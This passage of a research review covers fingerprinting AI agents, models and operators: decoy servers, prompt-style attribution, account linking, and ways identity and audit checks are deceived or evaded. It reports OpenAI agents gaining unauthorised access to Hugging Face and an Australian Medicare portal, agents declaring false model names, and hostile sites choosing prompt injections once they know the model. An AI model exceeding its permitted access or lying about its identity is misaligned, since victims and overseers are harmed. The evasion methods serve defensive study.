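One decoy uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. The server holds keys to electricity substations and opens a session only if the client states which model it runs. The agent then has to write a log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback note before it gets the keys. The server rejects text shorter than 80 characters and text the agent has already submitted. The defender gets both the model name the client declared and a sample of the agent's writing.

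Agents often declare several names. Across three decoys, agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs. One agent running Grok 4.6 tried to connect 123 times under 69 different names. Agents running 13 of the 15 models tested claimed at some point to be an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Pasquini and colleagues therefore take the first declared name that is in a valid format and not on a list of retired models and common placeholders. This rule was right in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name. When Yan and colleagues asked 25 models for their exact identity, only 8% of the answers were correct. The results probably differ because a harness often has the model's name in its settings, where the agent can find it. The decoy also keeps refusing bad answers until the agent provides a better one.

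Directly instructing an agent to name its model works much less well. In a separate test, Pasquini and colleagues set up a similar server with a standard prompt injection, a hidden command addressed to the model, that asked the agent to report its model. None of 30 runs produced the right name. The agents recognised the injection in every run, and some concluded that they were in a trap. When the server required the name as part of its connection procedure, 14 of 15 runs gave the right one.

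If no valid name appears, the system compares the agent's writing with templates for known models. It counts sequences of two to five characters, gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection, and finds the template with the highest cosine similarity. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on simulated attacks with seven kinds of goal, such as stealing credentials or staying hidden.

| Evidence | MCP decoy | Agent-to-agent decoy |
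|---|---|---|
| Declared name only | 88% | 90% |
| Writing style only | 45% | 54% |
| Writing style only, with a new kind of goal | 36% | 54% |
| Writing style only, with a new harness | 41% | 51% |
| Both combined | 90–91% | 92% |

The combined accuracy of 90 to 92% therefore depends mostly on agents giving their real names. Identifying models by writing style is still far more accurate than guessing, which would be right about 7% of the time. Writing style helps most with models that seldom identify themselves. For the model Hy3, it raised accuracy from 69% to 79%.

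The fallback also lets deliberate lies fool the system, because it ignores the writing whenever it finds a valid name. Pasquini and colleagues tested this by instructing six models to hide their identity and claim to be one of three other real models. The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs. The accuracy of declared names and the combined accuracy both fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of writing style alone fell only from 81% to 77%.

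As a defence, they suggest accepting a declared name only if the defender has a template for that model. This raised the combined accuracy under concealment from 8% to 79%. However, the three false names all belonged to models without templates, so the rule was certain to reject them. An attacker who claimed to be one of the 15 enrolled models would still pass. A better check might be to compare the writing with the declared model's template and answer "unknown" if the two don't match.

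The concealment test was also relatively easy for the style classifier. The templates included every model, harness and goal in the test, and the classifier's baseline accuracy was 81%, compared with 54% when it had to distinguish all 15 models. A determined attacker might tell the agent to write in another style, which Pasquini and colleagues did not test.

The experiments also did not measure how often the system would reject an unknown model. As described, the style classifier always returns the nearest template, even for an unknown model. The names agents declare can reveal new models, and an early deployment on real systems recorded an agent that appeared to be DeepSeek V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which was in the experiments. But in a real attack, the defender usually has no way to confirm a declared name.

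Pasquini and colleagues also discuss *Trace*, by Ediga and Chattopadhyay (2026), which identifies an agent's model family from the shell commands the agent runs on a decoy. It was correct in 98% of sessions, but it chose among only seven models, each from a different family, and was trained and tested on the same scenario. The lower scores for writing style come from a harder test with closely related models, so the difference in scores does not show that commands are better evidence than prose.

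#### Recognising the harness by its limits

A harness seems to influence what an agent writes less than the model does, so Pasquini and colleagues look for fixed rules in the harness's code. Their "fleet" decoy imitates a system for updating a group of servers and includes three kinds of test.

The decoy first exposes three credentials in a log: two login tokens and a password inside a web address. Some harnesses hide parts of secrets before the model reads them. Hermes Agent shortens both tokens but leaves the password visible. OpenClaw shortens the password and one of the tokens. OpenCode and Claude Code show all three in full. If the agent later sends back a shortened token, the defender can tell that a harness altered it and can identify the harness from the style of the shortening. If the agent sends the password in full, the harness is probably not OpenClaw.

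The decoy also delays one reply for 150 seconds without warning. Some harnesses stop a slow command after a fixed time, while others leave it running and let the model continue. The defender can see which side closes the connection and when, and whether the agent sends other requests in the meantime.

Finally, the decoy gives the agent several servers to check. If the model requests all the checks at once, some harnesses run them in parallel and others run them one at a time. Each check takes a second or two, so the defender can see whether the requests overlap.

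Each result leaves a set of possible harnesses, and the defender keeps only those that fit every result. For example, if one result leaves OpenCode and Claude Code and another leaves OpenCode and OpenClaw, the answer is OpenCode. This does not require training on attacks, because Pasquini and colleagues took the rules from the source code of about twenty harnesses.

The rules identified the correct harness in 92% of runs across four harnesses, ranging from 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw to 96% for Claude Code. In 44% of runs, the evidence was strict, meaning that the model could not have produced it by itself, and those answers were all correct. In most of the other runs, the defender had to rely on signs that were weaker because the model could have produced them itself. A model might set its own time limit, or make its requests one by one even though the harness could run them together.

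The figure for Claude Code is less certain because Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so some of the weaker signs could reflect that model's behaviour. The rules also depend on default settings. An attacker could change a time limit or turn off the setting that hides secrets, and a software update could do the same by accident. The defender would then need to revise the rules.

### Comparing the methods

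The studies differ in what the observer can see and how thoroughly they tested unknown identities.

| Method | What the observer has | Identities | Unknown models tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDAR (Wang and colleagues) | Control of the tasks and harness, and a full record of each run | 24 models in three harnesses | 4 | 90 runs to enrol a model in one harness, 6 runs per check |
| Browser traces (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | Actions and timings on its own pages | 14 models | Each of the 14 in turn | $2,890 in API fees for the whole dataset |
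| CAPTA (Yan and colleagues) | Answers to its own questions | 25 models queried directly, 7 inside agents | 5 to 20, queried directly | $485 to set up, about $5 to $17 per new model, 5 to 14 cents per check |
| Shibboleth, model (Pasquini and colleagues) | Names, text and requests sent to a decoy | 15 models | None | Six simulated attacks for each pairing of model and harness |
| Shibboleth, harness (Pasquini and colleagues) | Requests and timings at a decoy | 4 harnesses | Not applicable | Analysis of source code, no training runs |

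The accuracy figures can't be ranked against each other because the studies chose different models, and guessing would be right 25% of the time with four harnesses but only 4% with 25 models. Whoever pays for the agent's model also pays CAPTA's cost per check, because the agent has to process the questions.

An observer could combine the methods by first identifying the harness, then comparing the model with references from that harness. If the first step were right 92% of the time and the second 95%, and their errors were independent, both answers would be right about 87% of the time. None of these studies tested this combination. Training on several harnesses together may be simpler, as it was for the browsing agents, but it still requires examples from each harness.

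## Recognising the operator behind an agent or account

A defender who has identified the model and the harness still doesn't know who is running them. Thousands of customers may use the same coding agent with the same model, and a thief who takes over one of their accounts will use them too.

A service may want to confirm that an account's usual owner is giving the instructions. Ordinary biometrics can do this, at least when a person is typing rather than an agent. An investigator is more likely to ask whether one organisation is behind several accounts or attacks, and relies mainly on payment and network records to find out.

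### Recognising people by their prompts

In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) tested whether a service could recognise people by how they write prompts. They took 20 prompts from each of 1,034 users in WildChat-1M, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They kept only the first message of each conversation, because people tend to pick up a chatbot's vocabulary as they talk to it. Half of the prompts were shorter than about 100 characters.

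Each of five rounds enrolled about 828 users and kept the other 206 as impostors. An enrolled user's profile was the average vector of 16 of their prompts. The genuine score was the cosine similarity between that profile and another of the user's prompts. The impostor score was the highest similarity between an impostor's prompt and any enrolled profile. Separate classifiers, trained on the enrolled users, predicted the author of each prompt.

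| What the system compares | Right user ranked first | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Words and two-word phrases | 63.0% | 38.1% |
| Words and meaning combined | 64.2% | 42.1% |
| Short character sequences (the usual baseline) | 54.2% | 45.2% |
| Meaning, from a sentence embedding | 52.4% | 46.4% |
| Ten measures of style, such as word length and punctuation | 24.9% | 68.4% |

Guessing would name the right user about 0.1% of the time, so prompts contain some information about who sent them. An equal error rate of 38.1% would be too high for a login check, but these were not one-to-one trials. Each stranger's prompt had 828 chances to match, while each genuine prompt had one. At a threshold where 1% of strangers' prompts matched somebody, the word-based system accepted only 16.6% of genuine prompts. But the average chance of a stranger matching one particular profile at that threshold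 could have been as low as 1 in 83,000. Patel and colleagues do not report the one-to-one error rate.

The unequal number of chances probably also explains the last row, where strangers' best matches usually scored higher than genuine prompts did. Patel and colleagues instead conclude that people's styles are distinctive but inconsistent, because the gap between the average genuine and impostor scores, relative to the spread of the scores, was largest for the style measures. However, their formula takes the absolute value of the gap and so ignores which group scored higher. The area under the ROC curve was 0.276, which means that the impostor score was higher in about 72% of comparisons. Because the gap is in the wrong direction, it is not evidence that style is distinctive.

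#### Style or topic?

The word counts may reflect what people ask about more than how they write. Someone who returns daily to the same novel or spreadsheet will keep repeating its names and technical terms. Patel and colleagues argue that people can be identified by their wording, because word counts outperform the embedding of meaning, but those counts include all the words that reveal the topic.

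Two of Patel and colleagues' results suggest that topic matters. When a program paraphrased every test prompt, the combined system still ranked the right user first 42.9% of the time. When they replaced up to 30% of adjectives and adverbs with synonyms but left the nouns and verbs alone, accuracy barely changed. Neither result is conclusive, since a paraphrase can keep some of the original phrasing and noun choice can also reflect style. A better test would enrol people on one topic, test them on another, and use impostors who ask about the same things. Patel and colleagues describe no such control.

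A security team might accept topic as evidence, because an account that suddenly switches from tax law to malware deserves a second look regardless of writing style. But the same rule would also flag an honest customer who has just changed jobs.

The "users" in the study are also hashed IP addresses, not verified people. Everyone in an office may share one address, and a home's IP address may change from month to month. Patel and colleagues say that this makes the task harder, so their results are a lower bound. But it could make the task easier if, for example, one address belongs to a program that repeatedly sends the same template.

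With all 1,034 users enrolled, accuracy rose from 38.7% with five prompts per user to 57.3% with ten and 62.3% with twenty. It was 76.9% when the system had to choose among only 100 users. In every test the system classified a single prompt, so a service that combined all the prompts in a session might do better.

#### When an agent does the typing

Keystroke biometrics measures how long a person holds down each key and pauses between keys. Mouse biometrics measures the speed and path of the pointer. Both require a person to operate the device by hand. If a customer asks an agent to pay a bill, the bank's website receives clicks and text from the agent's harness, so a strict check would reject the genuine customer. If the bank loosened the check to let agents in, it couldn't distinguish the customer's agent from a thief's copy of the same product. The timings might still help to identify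 the model, as they did for Lugoloobi and colleagues, but not the person.

The customer may still type an instruction to the agent, so the agent's developer could measure the customer's typing rhythm there instead. That won't work when the customer speaks the instruction or schedules the task in advance.

Prompt style has a similar problem. One agent may write prompts for another, or a program may expand a person's short request into a page of instructions. The wording then comes largely from a model that many other customers use. In the paraphrasing test, the closest measurement of this effect, the combined system's equal error rate rose from 42.1% to 70.3%. A service could enrol people using rewritten prompts, but the remaining identifying signals would probably be mostly their topics and working hours.

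For an important action such as a large payment, asking the person to approve it on a device that holds a secret key seems better than inferring their presence from behaviour. A signed agent identity could then carry a record of that approval.

### Linking accounts to one organisation

A company that hosts a model has its customers' prompts, payment details and network addresses, the time of every request, and metadata such as the client software's name. To link accounts, its investigators look for coincidences that would be unlikely if the accounts were unrelated.

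A feature shared by two accounts is stronger evidence of a link between them when fewer unrelated accounts have it. Two accounts that pay with the same card are very probably connected, but two that share an IP address may not be if the address belongs to a university. Accounts that start and stop together at odd hours are more suspicious than accounts that all start at nine in the morning. Thousands of customers may send the same prompt template because they installed the same app.

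Several matches between accounts can also have one innocent cause. Suppose a reseller pays for all its accounts with a few cards, routes their traffic through its own servers and spreads its customers' requests evenly across the accounts. Payment, network and timing data will link the accounts, even though the customers have no connection to each other. The evidence correctly identifies the reseller, but it would be a mistake to treat the customers as one organisation.

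A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a method that wrongly links only one unrelated pair in a million would still make about 500,000 false links. Joining links into groups spreads the errors further. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an address with C, the investigator may put A and C in the same group with no direct evidence connecting them. Investigators can reduce these risks by starting with a few suspicious accounts and requiring more than one kind of evidence for each link.

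#### Anthropic's accusation against three laboratories

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), for example, Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, so that they could train their own models on the answers. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign "with high confidence".

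| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts; request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure indicators; timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

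Anthropic also mentions matching IP addresses and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic are evidence that somebody was coordinating the DeepSeek accounts, but a reseller could leave the same traces. Linking the accounts to a named laboratory depends mostly on the metadata, and Anthropic does not say what that metadata was. A researcher's work email address, for example, would be strong evidence unless somebody had planted it.

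Prompts help establish an operator's purpose. Anthropic gives the example of a template that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request looks ordinary, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability. A popular business app could also send many similar prompts, though it would have less reason to spread them over fraudulent accounts.

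Anthropic also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A laboratory copying the best available model would do that, but so might a reseller whose customers all want the newest model. Anthropic says the laboratories bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. So for some accounts "the operator" could mean either the reseller that controlled the account or the laboratory that wrote the prompts, and one account may have carried requests from several customers.

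Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic published no account records, addresses or metadata, and did not name the partners. It did not say how often its method links accounts wrongly, or how it separated a laboratory's requests from those of a reseller's other customers. It also competes with the three companies and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. The accusation may still be true, and Anthropic has good reasons not to publish customer data or reveal its detection methods. But it could let an independent auditor test the method on accounts whose owners are known, including large customers with many accounts, and publish the error rate.

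According to Just Security, OpenAI separately told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. This makes Anthropic's claim about DeepSeek more plausible, but it does not confirm who controlled any particular Claude account, and it is not evidence about Moonshot or MiniMax.

### What two victims could learn from their own logs

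Neither of two organisations that OpenAI's agents broke into in the summer of 2026 worked out on its own who was responsible.

Hugging Face did not name an operator when it disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI's technical report explains how the two companies traced the intrusion to OpenAI. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity linked to one of its tests, but nothing yet suggested a connection to Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after finding that the intruder had taken them. In its investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the network name of an OpenAI server.

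Hugging Face's records contained a clue pointing to OpenAI, though the report doesn't say when anyone noticed it. The server's name alone would not have been enough to identify the operator, because intruders often work through other victims' machines and OpenAI could have been one of those victims. The matching credentials, account and server name together made a coincidence very unlikely.

In the Australian case, the target did not notice the intrusion. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, on June 18 (June 19 in Australia). According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and emailed the government on September 10, 84 days after it happened.

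Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails released in November to describe the response. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw it about a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on September 15 and checked their logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI said. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

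A web server's log typically records the time, source address and content of each request. If the portal kept such a log, staff could probably have found the unusual requests in June and seen what they reached. They could have traced the requests to OpenAI only if the agent had connected from an address with a known link to the company. A cloud provider's address would have led them to the provider, which might not have named its customer. The log would not have shown that the agent was trying to answer a research question, so staff could not have used it to tell whether the access was an accident or espionage.

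Failed attempts are also easy to overlook. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's dealings with three other websites as "entirely normal", but the later timeline includes a failed attempt to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

In both cases, the victim needed information from the operator. A company's admission that its agent was responsible is fairly easy to believe, because the company has little to gain from a false admission. Its assurance that the agent saw no patient records deserves more scrutiny, and the victim's logs are the best independent check. An organisation that deleted its logs after 60 days would no longer have had the relevant ones by September 10.

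Faster reports would help, except when the operator is a criminal with every reason to stay silent. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, according to Kwon, OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about a later case within 48 hours. An Australian government review has since recommended mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within set time limits, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

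### Privacy and the cost of mistakes

A method that links a criminal's accounts can also link an ordinary person's. Someone may use a work account under their own name and a pseudonymous one to ask about an illness. A company that holds prompts from both could try to match them without asking or telling the user. Patel and colleagues raise this danger themselves, and their results suggest that such matches would often be wrong, particularly if the person's second account is not in the collection. But a wrong match could still harm a named person by attributing someone else's medical questions to them.

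An eavesdropper may be able to infer a user's occupation without reading any prompts. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recognised agents from their encrypted traffic with an F1 score of 0.866, then guessed each user's occupation from the agents used over time. Their top three guesses, out of 12 occupational groups, included the right one for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where people are likely to use language models, and for 58.9% across all occupations. For 49 real participants, the figure was 69.1%, based on which agents they preferred to use, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be between 55% and 80%. Random guessing would give 25% if the groups were equally common.

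Attribution errors can also harm innocent people. If a provider closes every account in a reseller's network, the reseller's unrelated customers lose access too, and some may not know that the accounts were fraudulent. Publicly naming an organisation is harder to undo. On July 30, Hugging Face had to correct its description of who else was involved in the intrusion into its systems, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The people who maintain ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI's agents were taking, had no part in OpenAI's use of it. An unknown third party had put some of the outside software online under the name CyberGym. Investigators should therefore require much more evidence to name somebody than to temporarily limit an account, and should give the accused a way to challenge the finding.

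#### When behaviour counts as biometric data in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about an identified or identifiable living person. It still applies when a code replaces the person's name, if the company holding the data can reasonably find out who the person is. A hashed IP address with a list of prompts can therefore be personal data.

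Article 4 of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms that person's unique identification. An ordinary log of keystrokes or prompts does not automatically qualify, but a typing profile that a bank uses to confirm a customer's identity very probably does. The introduction to the EU's AI Act lists keystroke characteristics among the features that biometric identification can use.

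A profile like those in *PromptPrint* is harder to classify. It results from technical processing of behaviour, but a system that ranks the right person first 63% of the time arguably doesn't allow unique identification. The GDPR sets no minimum accuracy, so a company that built such profiles to pick out individuals would be taking a legal risk if it relied on their poor accuracy to argue that the definition doesn't apply.

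The classification matters because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. For ordinary personal data, a company can often rely on its legitimate interests, which the GDPR says may include preventing fraud. A provider that links accounts by card numbers and IP addresses would normally fall under this looser rule, but it would still have to show that the processing was necessary and weigh it against the users' rights.

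The GDPR protects people, not companies or software, so a laboratory's name is not personal data and a model's fingerprint is not biometric data. The names of the researchers Anthropic traced accounts to would meet the definition of personal data, though the GDPR may not apply to an American company's records about people in China. A personal agent's activity log can also be personal data, because it may reveal what the agent's owner buys, reads and worries about, even if a model chose every click.

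## How identity checks are deceived, and how to test for it

Most of the error rates so far come from experiments in which nobody tried to fool the verifier. A dishonest provider, or a developer hiding a copied model, will look for the weakest step in the check.

| Step | Threat | Who gains | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | A false reference | A provider whose substitute becomes the standard for later checks | Control of the source the verifier trusts, or of the route to it |
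| Probing | The genuine model answers recognised probes | A provider that serves a cheaper model to everyone else | Control of the service, and some idea of what probes look like |
| Response | Altered or replayed answers | The same provider, or a developer hiding a copied model | Control of what the service returns |
| Comparison | Impersonation | A provider selling a weak model as a strong one, or an agent posing as a trusted one | Samples of the target's behaviour, and control of one's own system |
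| Comparison | Evasion | A developer hiding a copied model, or an attacker avoiding recognition | Control of one's own model, harness or instructions |
| Decision | Leaked scores or references | Anyone attempting impersonation or evasion | The verifier's files, or repeated chances to see a score |
| Ownership claim | A false claim to someone else's model | A developer who wants licence fees or a rival's withdrawal | A fingerprint registered before the other model appears |

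### From enrolment to decision

If the reference is false, the check accepts the substituted model and rejects the genuine one. The verifier can detect this when two supposedly trusted sources disagree, so it should collect references from two sources that don't share a route, such as the developer's API and a downloaded copy of the weights. Bruckner collected all his references through OpenRouter. That was enough to measure how well his method works, but if a provider was already substituting a model, the reference collected from that provider describes the substitute.

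A provider that recognises a verifier's probes can deceive an identity check even when the reference is perfect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that compares incoming questions with known benchmarks and sends any match to the genuine model, which can also supply genuine token probabilities. The provider could also substitute another model less often for an account that keeps repeating a prompt. To detect this, the verifier can mix published questions with unpublished ones of the same kind and send them from an ordinary customer account. An endpoint that passes the check on the published questions but fails it on the unpublished ones is probably treating audits differently.

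Owners who plant a secret string in a model have a similar problem, because a thief can block odd-looking inputs. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) considers a thief who filters inputs by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, so it requires the owner's trigger prompts to be statistically close to natural text.

Whoever runs the service can also change the answers. *SIF* (2026), which fingerprints models that read both images and text, assumes a thief who can monitor inputs and replace responses. Changing only the final text leaves other evidence, so tidying an agent's replies defeated a text-based test but not LIDAR.

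Replayed answers may be detectable by their speed and lack of variety, but rewording the questions is a better defence. A reported cache hit, as in 13.4% of requests in Bruckner's study, isn't evidence of replay, because this kind of cache stores the model's processing of the question, and the model still generates a new answer.

A provider can also return less information. Cai and colleagues report that several major providers removed or restricted a setting after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full output scores. A provider may do this honestly to protect its model from copying, so missing probabilities should make the verifier less certain but should not count as evidence of fraud.

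The simplest impersonation is a false name in the system prompt. When Cai and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Llama, some occasionally named their real developer anyway. A verifier can't rely on this happening and still has to compare behaviour.

Evasion is usually easier than impersonation, because an evader can change its behaviour in any way that moves it away from its own reference, while an impersonator has to come close to a particular target's reference. A successful evader matches no reference, or has lost some of its ability. The verifier should then answer "unknown", since a failed match doesn't rule out the suspect.

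An adversary that sees a numerical score can tell whether its last change helped, so the verifier should return only a verdict, limit repeated attempts, and watch for attempts that gradually approach the threshold. References are harder to protect, because an auditor who names a company should show it the evidence. For example, dishonest providers can study the prompts and raw answers that Bruckner published. An auditor can publish a hash of the probe list before the audit and the list itself afterwards, then use new probes next time. The hash proves that the auditor did not choose the probes after seeing the answers.

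### Passing the test without running the model

Bruckner distinguishes three kinds of dishonest provider. The first substitutes a model without looking at the traffic. The second recognises published probes and sends them to the genuine model. The third tries to reproduce the genuine model's answers to any everyday question. He argues that the third would in effect be honest, because matching model X on arbitrary prompts is "tantamount to running X".

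That is convincing for a model that matches the genuine one on every input. But a verifier tests few inputs and has to tolerate some differences, so an impostor can pass by roughly matching on those inputs. Bruckner's full fingerprint is forty short lists of answer frequencies. Reproducing them takes far less ability than matching the genuine model at writing and programming.

Averaging distances across questions can make imitation even easier. Suppose an impostor matches the genuine model on nine out of ten kinds of question and behaves like an unrelated model on the tenth. Bruckner's median distance is 0.140 for the same model and 0.463 for different models, so the impostor's average distance would be roughly 0.9 × 0.140 + 0.1 × 0.463, or 0.17. That is below his median of 0.227 between providers of the same model, so a verifier who accepts ordinary differences between providers would also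 accept this impostor.

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) demonstrated such imitation in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* with an attack called GhostPrint. With it, models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters often passed fingerprint tests as models of 7 to 14 billion, though less often when the test compared whole distributions of answers.

The verifier's main defence is to make its questions unpredictable. A request for a colour or a city can be worded in many ways and in many languages, and Bruckner proposes choosing the wording at audit time and mixing the probes with ordinary traffic. If an impostor has prepared for 90% of the kinds of question a verifier might ask, the chance that it has prepared for all of 16 kinds chosen at random is about 19%, and for 40 kinds it is 1.5%. To benefit, the verifier has to look for failures on individual questions, because an average can hide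 them, and know how often honest providers fail on them.

The provider's filter determines how ordinary the probes need to look, and it doesn't have to be accurate. A provider could send the most suspicious tenth of all requests to the genuine model and still keep about 90% of its savings, so a probe has to stay out of that tenth. Bruckner's questions look ordinary individually, but he asks each one fifteen times and requires a one-word answer, which is an unusual pattern. The rank test by Zhu and colleagues sends each prompt once, so it should be harder to spot.

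Rewording the questions has not been proved to work either. Bruckner describes his fingerprint as robust to paraphrase but leaves the experiment to future work. If wording does change the answers, the verifier can also send each new question to the trusted reference, which takes extra queries. If it doesn't, an impostor trained on one wording may answer the others correctly too. New wording can get past a filter that searches for known text, but exposing an imitation probably takes new kinds of question. It is also unclear how much fresh questions add to an impostor's costs, and whether a cheap model could pass as one of the most capable.

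### How much the adversary knows

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how evasion depends on the adversary's knowledge. Its method, LLMPrint, tests whether a suspect model descends from an owner's model. The owner builds 300 prompts that each make the model choose between two words from one category, such as two animals. The owner tunes each prompt until the model slightly prefers one word, because an unrelated model is unlikely to share so many narrow preferences.

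A suspect model's score is the share of the 300 preferences it repeats. The threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the average score of 13 unrelated models. If the service returns only text, the owner sends each prompt 100 times and counts the answers, which takes 30,000 requests.

In tests that used only text, LLMPrint found 94.4% of 90 further-trained versions of Llama 3 8B and 83.3% of 24 quantised ones, with no false positives. In the Stemma comparison, however, it found only 7.1% of related pairs. Different prompt formats probably explain part of the gap, so the method may be fragile even when nobody is attacking it.

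Hu and colleagues then took derivatives that LLMPrint had correctly identified and tried to remove the fingerprint.

| What the adversary knows | Derivatives still detected |
|---|---|
| The prompts, word pairs and settings | 0% |
| The method, its settings and the fixed opening of each prompt, but not the word pairs | 16.7% |
| Only the general idea | 96.7% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that LLMPrint is strongly robust, but this is true only against the least informed adversary. The adversary who lacked the word pairs still escaped detection five times out of six. Hu and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an adversary to know the opening of the prompts, but their paper prints the opening and settings they used, so an owner would at least have to change them. They also don't report whether the altered models remained useful, which matters because a thief gains little from escaping detection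 if it ruins the model.

Another test measured how many of the prompts filters would block. One filter let 95.0% through and another 80.7%, and the prompts that got through still identified over 92% of the further-trained versions. But these filters judge each prompt separately. A provider that saw a fifth of one customer's prompts flagged could start treating everything from that customer differently.

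### When the accuser is dishonest

Someone who claims to own a model may be lying. *iSeal* (2025) points out that some fingerprints consist of features that anyone with API access can extract and present as proof of ownership. A dishonest developer can also choose test questions that nearly every good model answers alike, register its own model's answers as a fingerprint, and then claim that a rival's later model is a copy. Registration is meant to stop people from inventing evidence later, but here the early date supports the false claim.

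A false fingerprint also matches models that nobody thinks are related. The verifier should therefore test the fingerprint on many independent models of the same kind before accepting a claim, including some released after the fingerprint was registered.

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone making a false ownership claim can make independent image classifiers look like copies by choosing the test images. It tested ModelDiff, an existing method that measures how far a suspect model's behaviour is from that of the owner's model. With ordinary test images of dogs, the average distance was 0.131 for independent models and 0.108 for real copies. With images chosen to support a false claim, the average for independent models fell to 0.093, which is lower than the average for real copies on ordinary images.

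FIT-Print makes the owner commit in advance to a pattern of 256 black and white squares, such as a small logo. The owner then adjusts the test images until the model's outputs match it. A suspect counts as a copy if it gets no more than 80 squares wrong, based on a threshold of 31.6%. Random outputs would get about 128 wrong, and would pass no more than about once in a billion attempts.

The method identified all 48 copies in the main experiment, including fine-tuned models and models trained to imitate the original's outputs. It gave no false alarms in 144 comparisons with independent models, while five earlier methods that also needed only query access gave false alarms in 4.0 to 39.6% of them. Shao and colleagues also tested whether a dishonest owner could tune the images to make other people's models look like copies. Every independent model they tested still made too many errors to count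 as a copy.

This evidence is good but narrower than the perfect scores suggest. The one-in-a-billion figure is calculated for random test inputs, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof for inputs chosen by a dishonest owner. The 144 comparisons involved only four small image classifiers and their derivatives. A trial with two old language models, GPT-2 and BERT, measured only whether the method recognised them.

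FIT-Print also resisted removal by adversaries who did not have the test images. Knowing only the pattern, they could raise the average error rate of one version from 4.7% to just 14.9%, well below the limit. Adversaries who had the images would be a harder test, since those with the corresponding knowledge defeated LLMPrint completely. The method also depends on a trusted registry of dated fingerprints, which doesn't exist yet. Shao and colleagues suggest that intellectual property offices or AI regulators could run one.

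*iSeal* keeps a secret in a program outside the model, so someone who has only the weights can't reconstruct the fingerprint.

### When identification helps an attacker

A hostile website can recognise an agent's model by the same methods as an honest one. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn of this in their study of browsing agents. A site owner who knows the model can choose hostile instructions already known to work on it, or search for new ones among far fewer possibilities. The owner needs only a script on the site's pages, and the agent's user probably wouldn't notice.

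An attacker also needs much less accurate identification than a verifier. On unfamiliar tasks, the browser classifiers scored 50% or less, which is too poor to support an accusation. But a hostile site that guesses wrong may lose only one attempt, and it can try the next most likely model on a later visit. If related models share weaknesses, identifying the family may be enough. Retraining the classifier takes seconds once the site has recorded visits from a new model. The preference questions that Yan and colleagues designed for honest services could also work on a hostile site.

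The sites in the browser experiments only observed the agents, so the results don't show how much more often an attack succeeds when the attacker knows the model. Bruckner thinks his method has little offensive value. That is reasonable for an endpoint whose model name is already public, but an agent's operator may have kept the name private.

Random pauses give only temporary protection, so an operator should assume that hostile sites can identify the model, and should limit what the agent may do after reading a page. A signed statement of identity has the advantage that the agent can show it only to sites its operator trusts, whereas every site the agent visits can observe its behaviour.

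### Testing a claim of robustness

Anyone who calls a fingerprint robust should say which adversary it resists. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) sets a good example. In its scheme, a provider commits to a record for every request, and the verifier checks a random sample of sessions. The paper assumes that a dishonest provider knows the probes, the threshold and the form of the scoring formula. It also tests a stronger adversary who can calculate how changes to the model would affect part of the score. It lists the cases it does not cover, including unaudited sessions and full retraining to fit the published probes.

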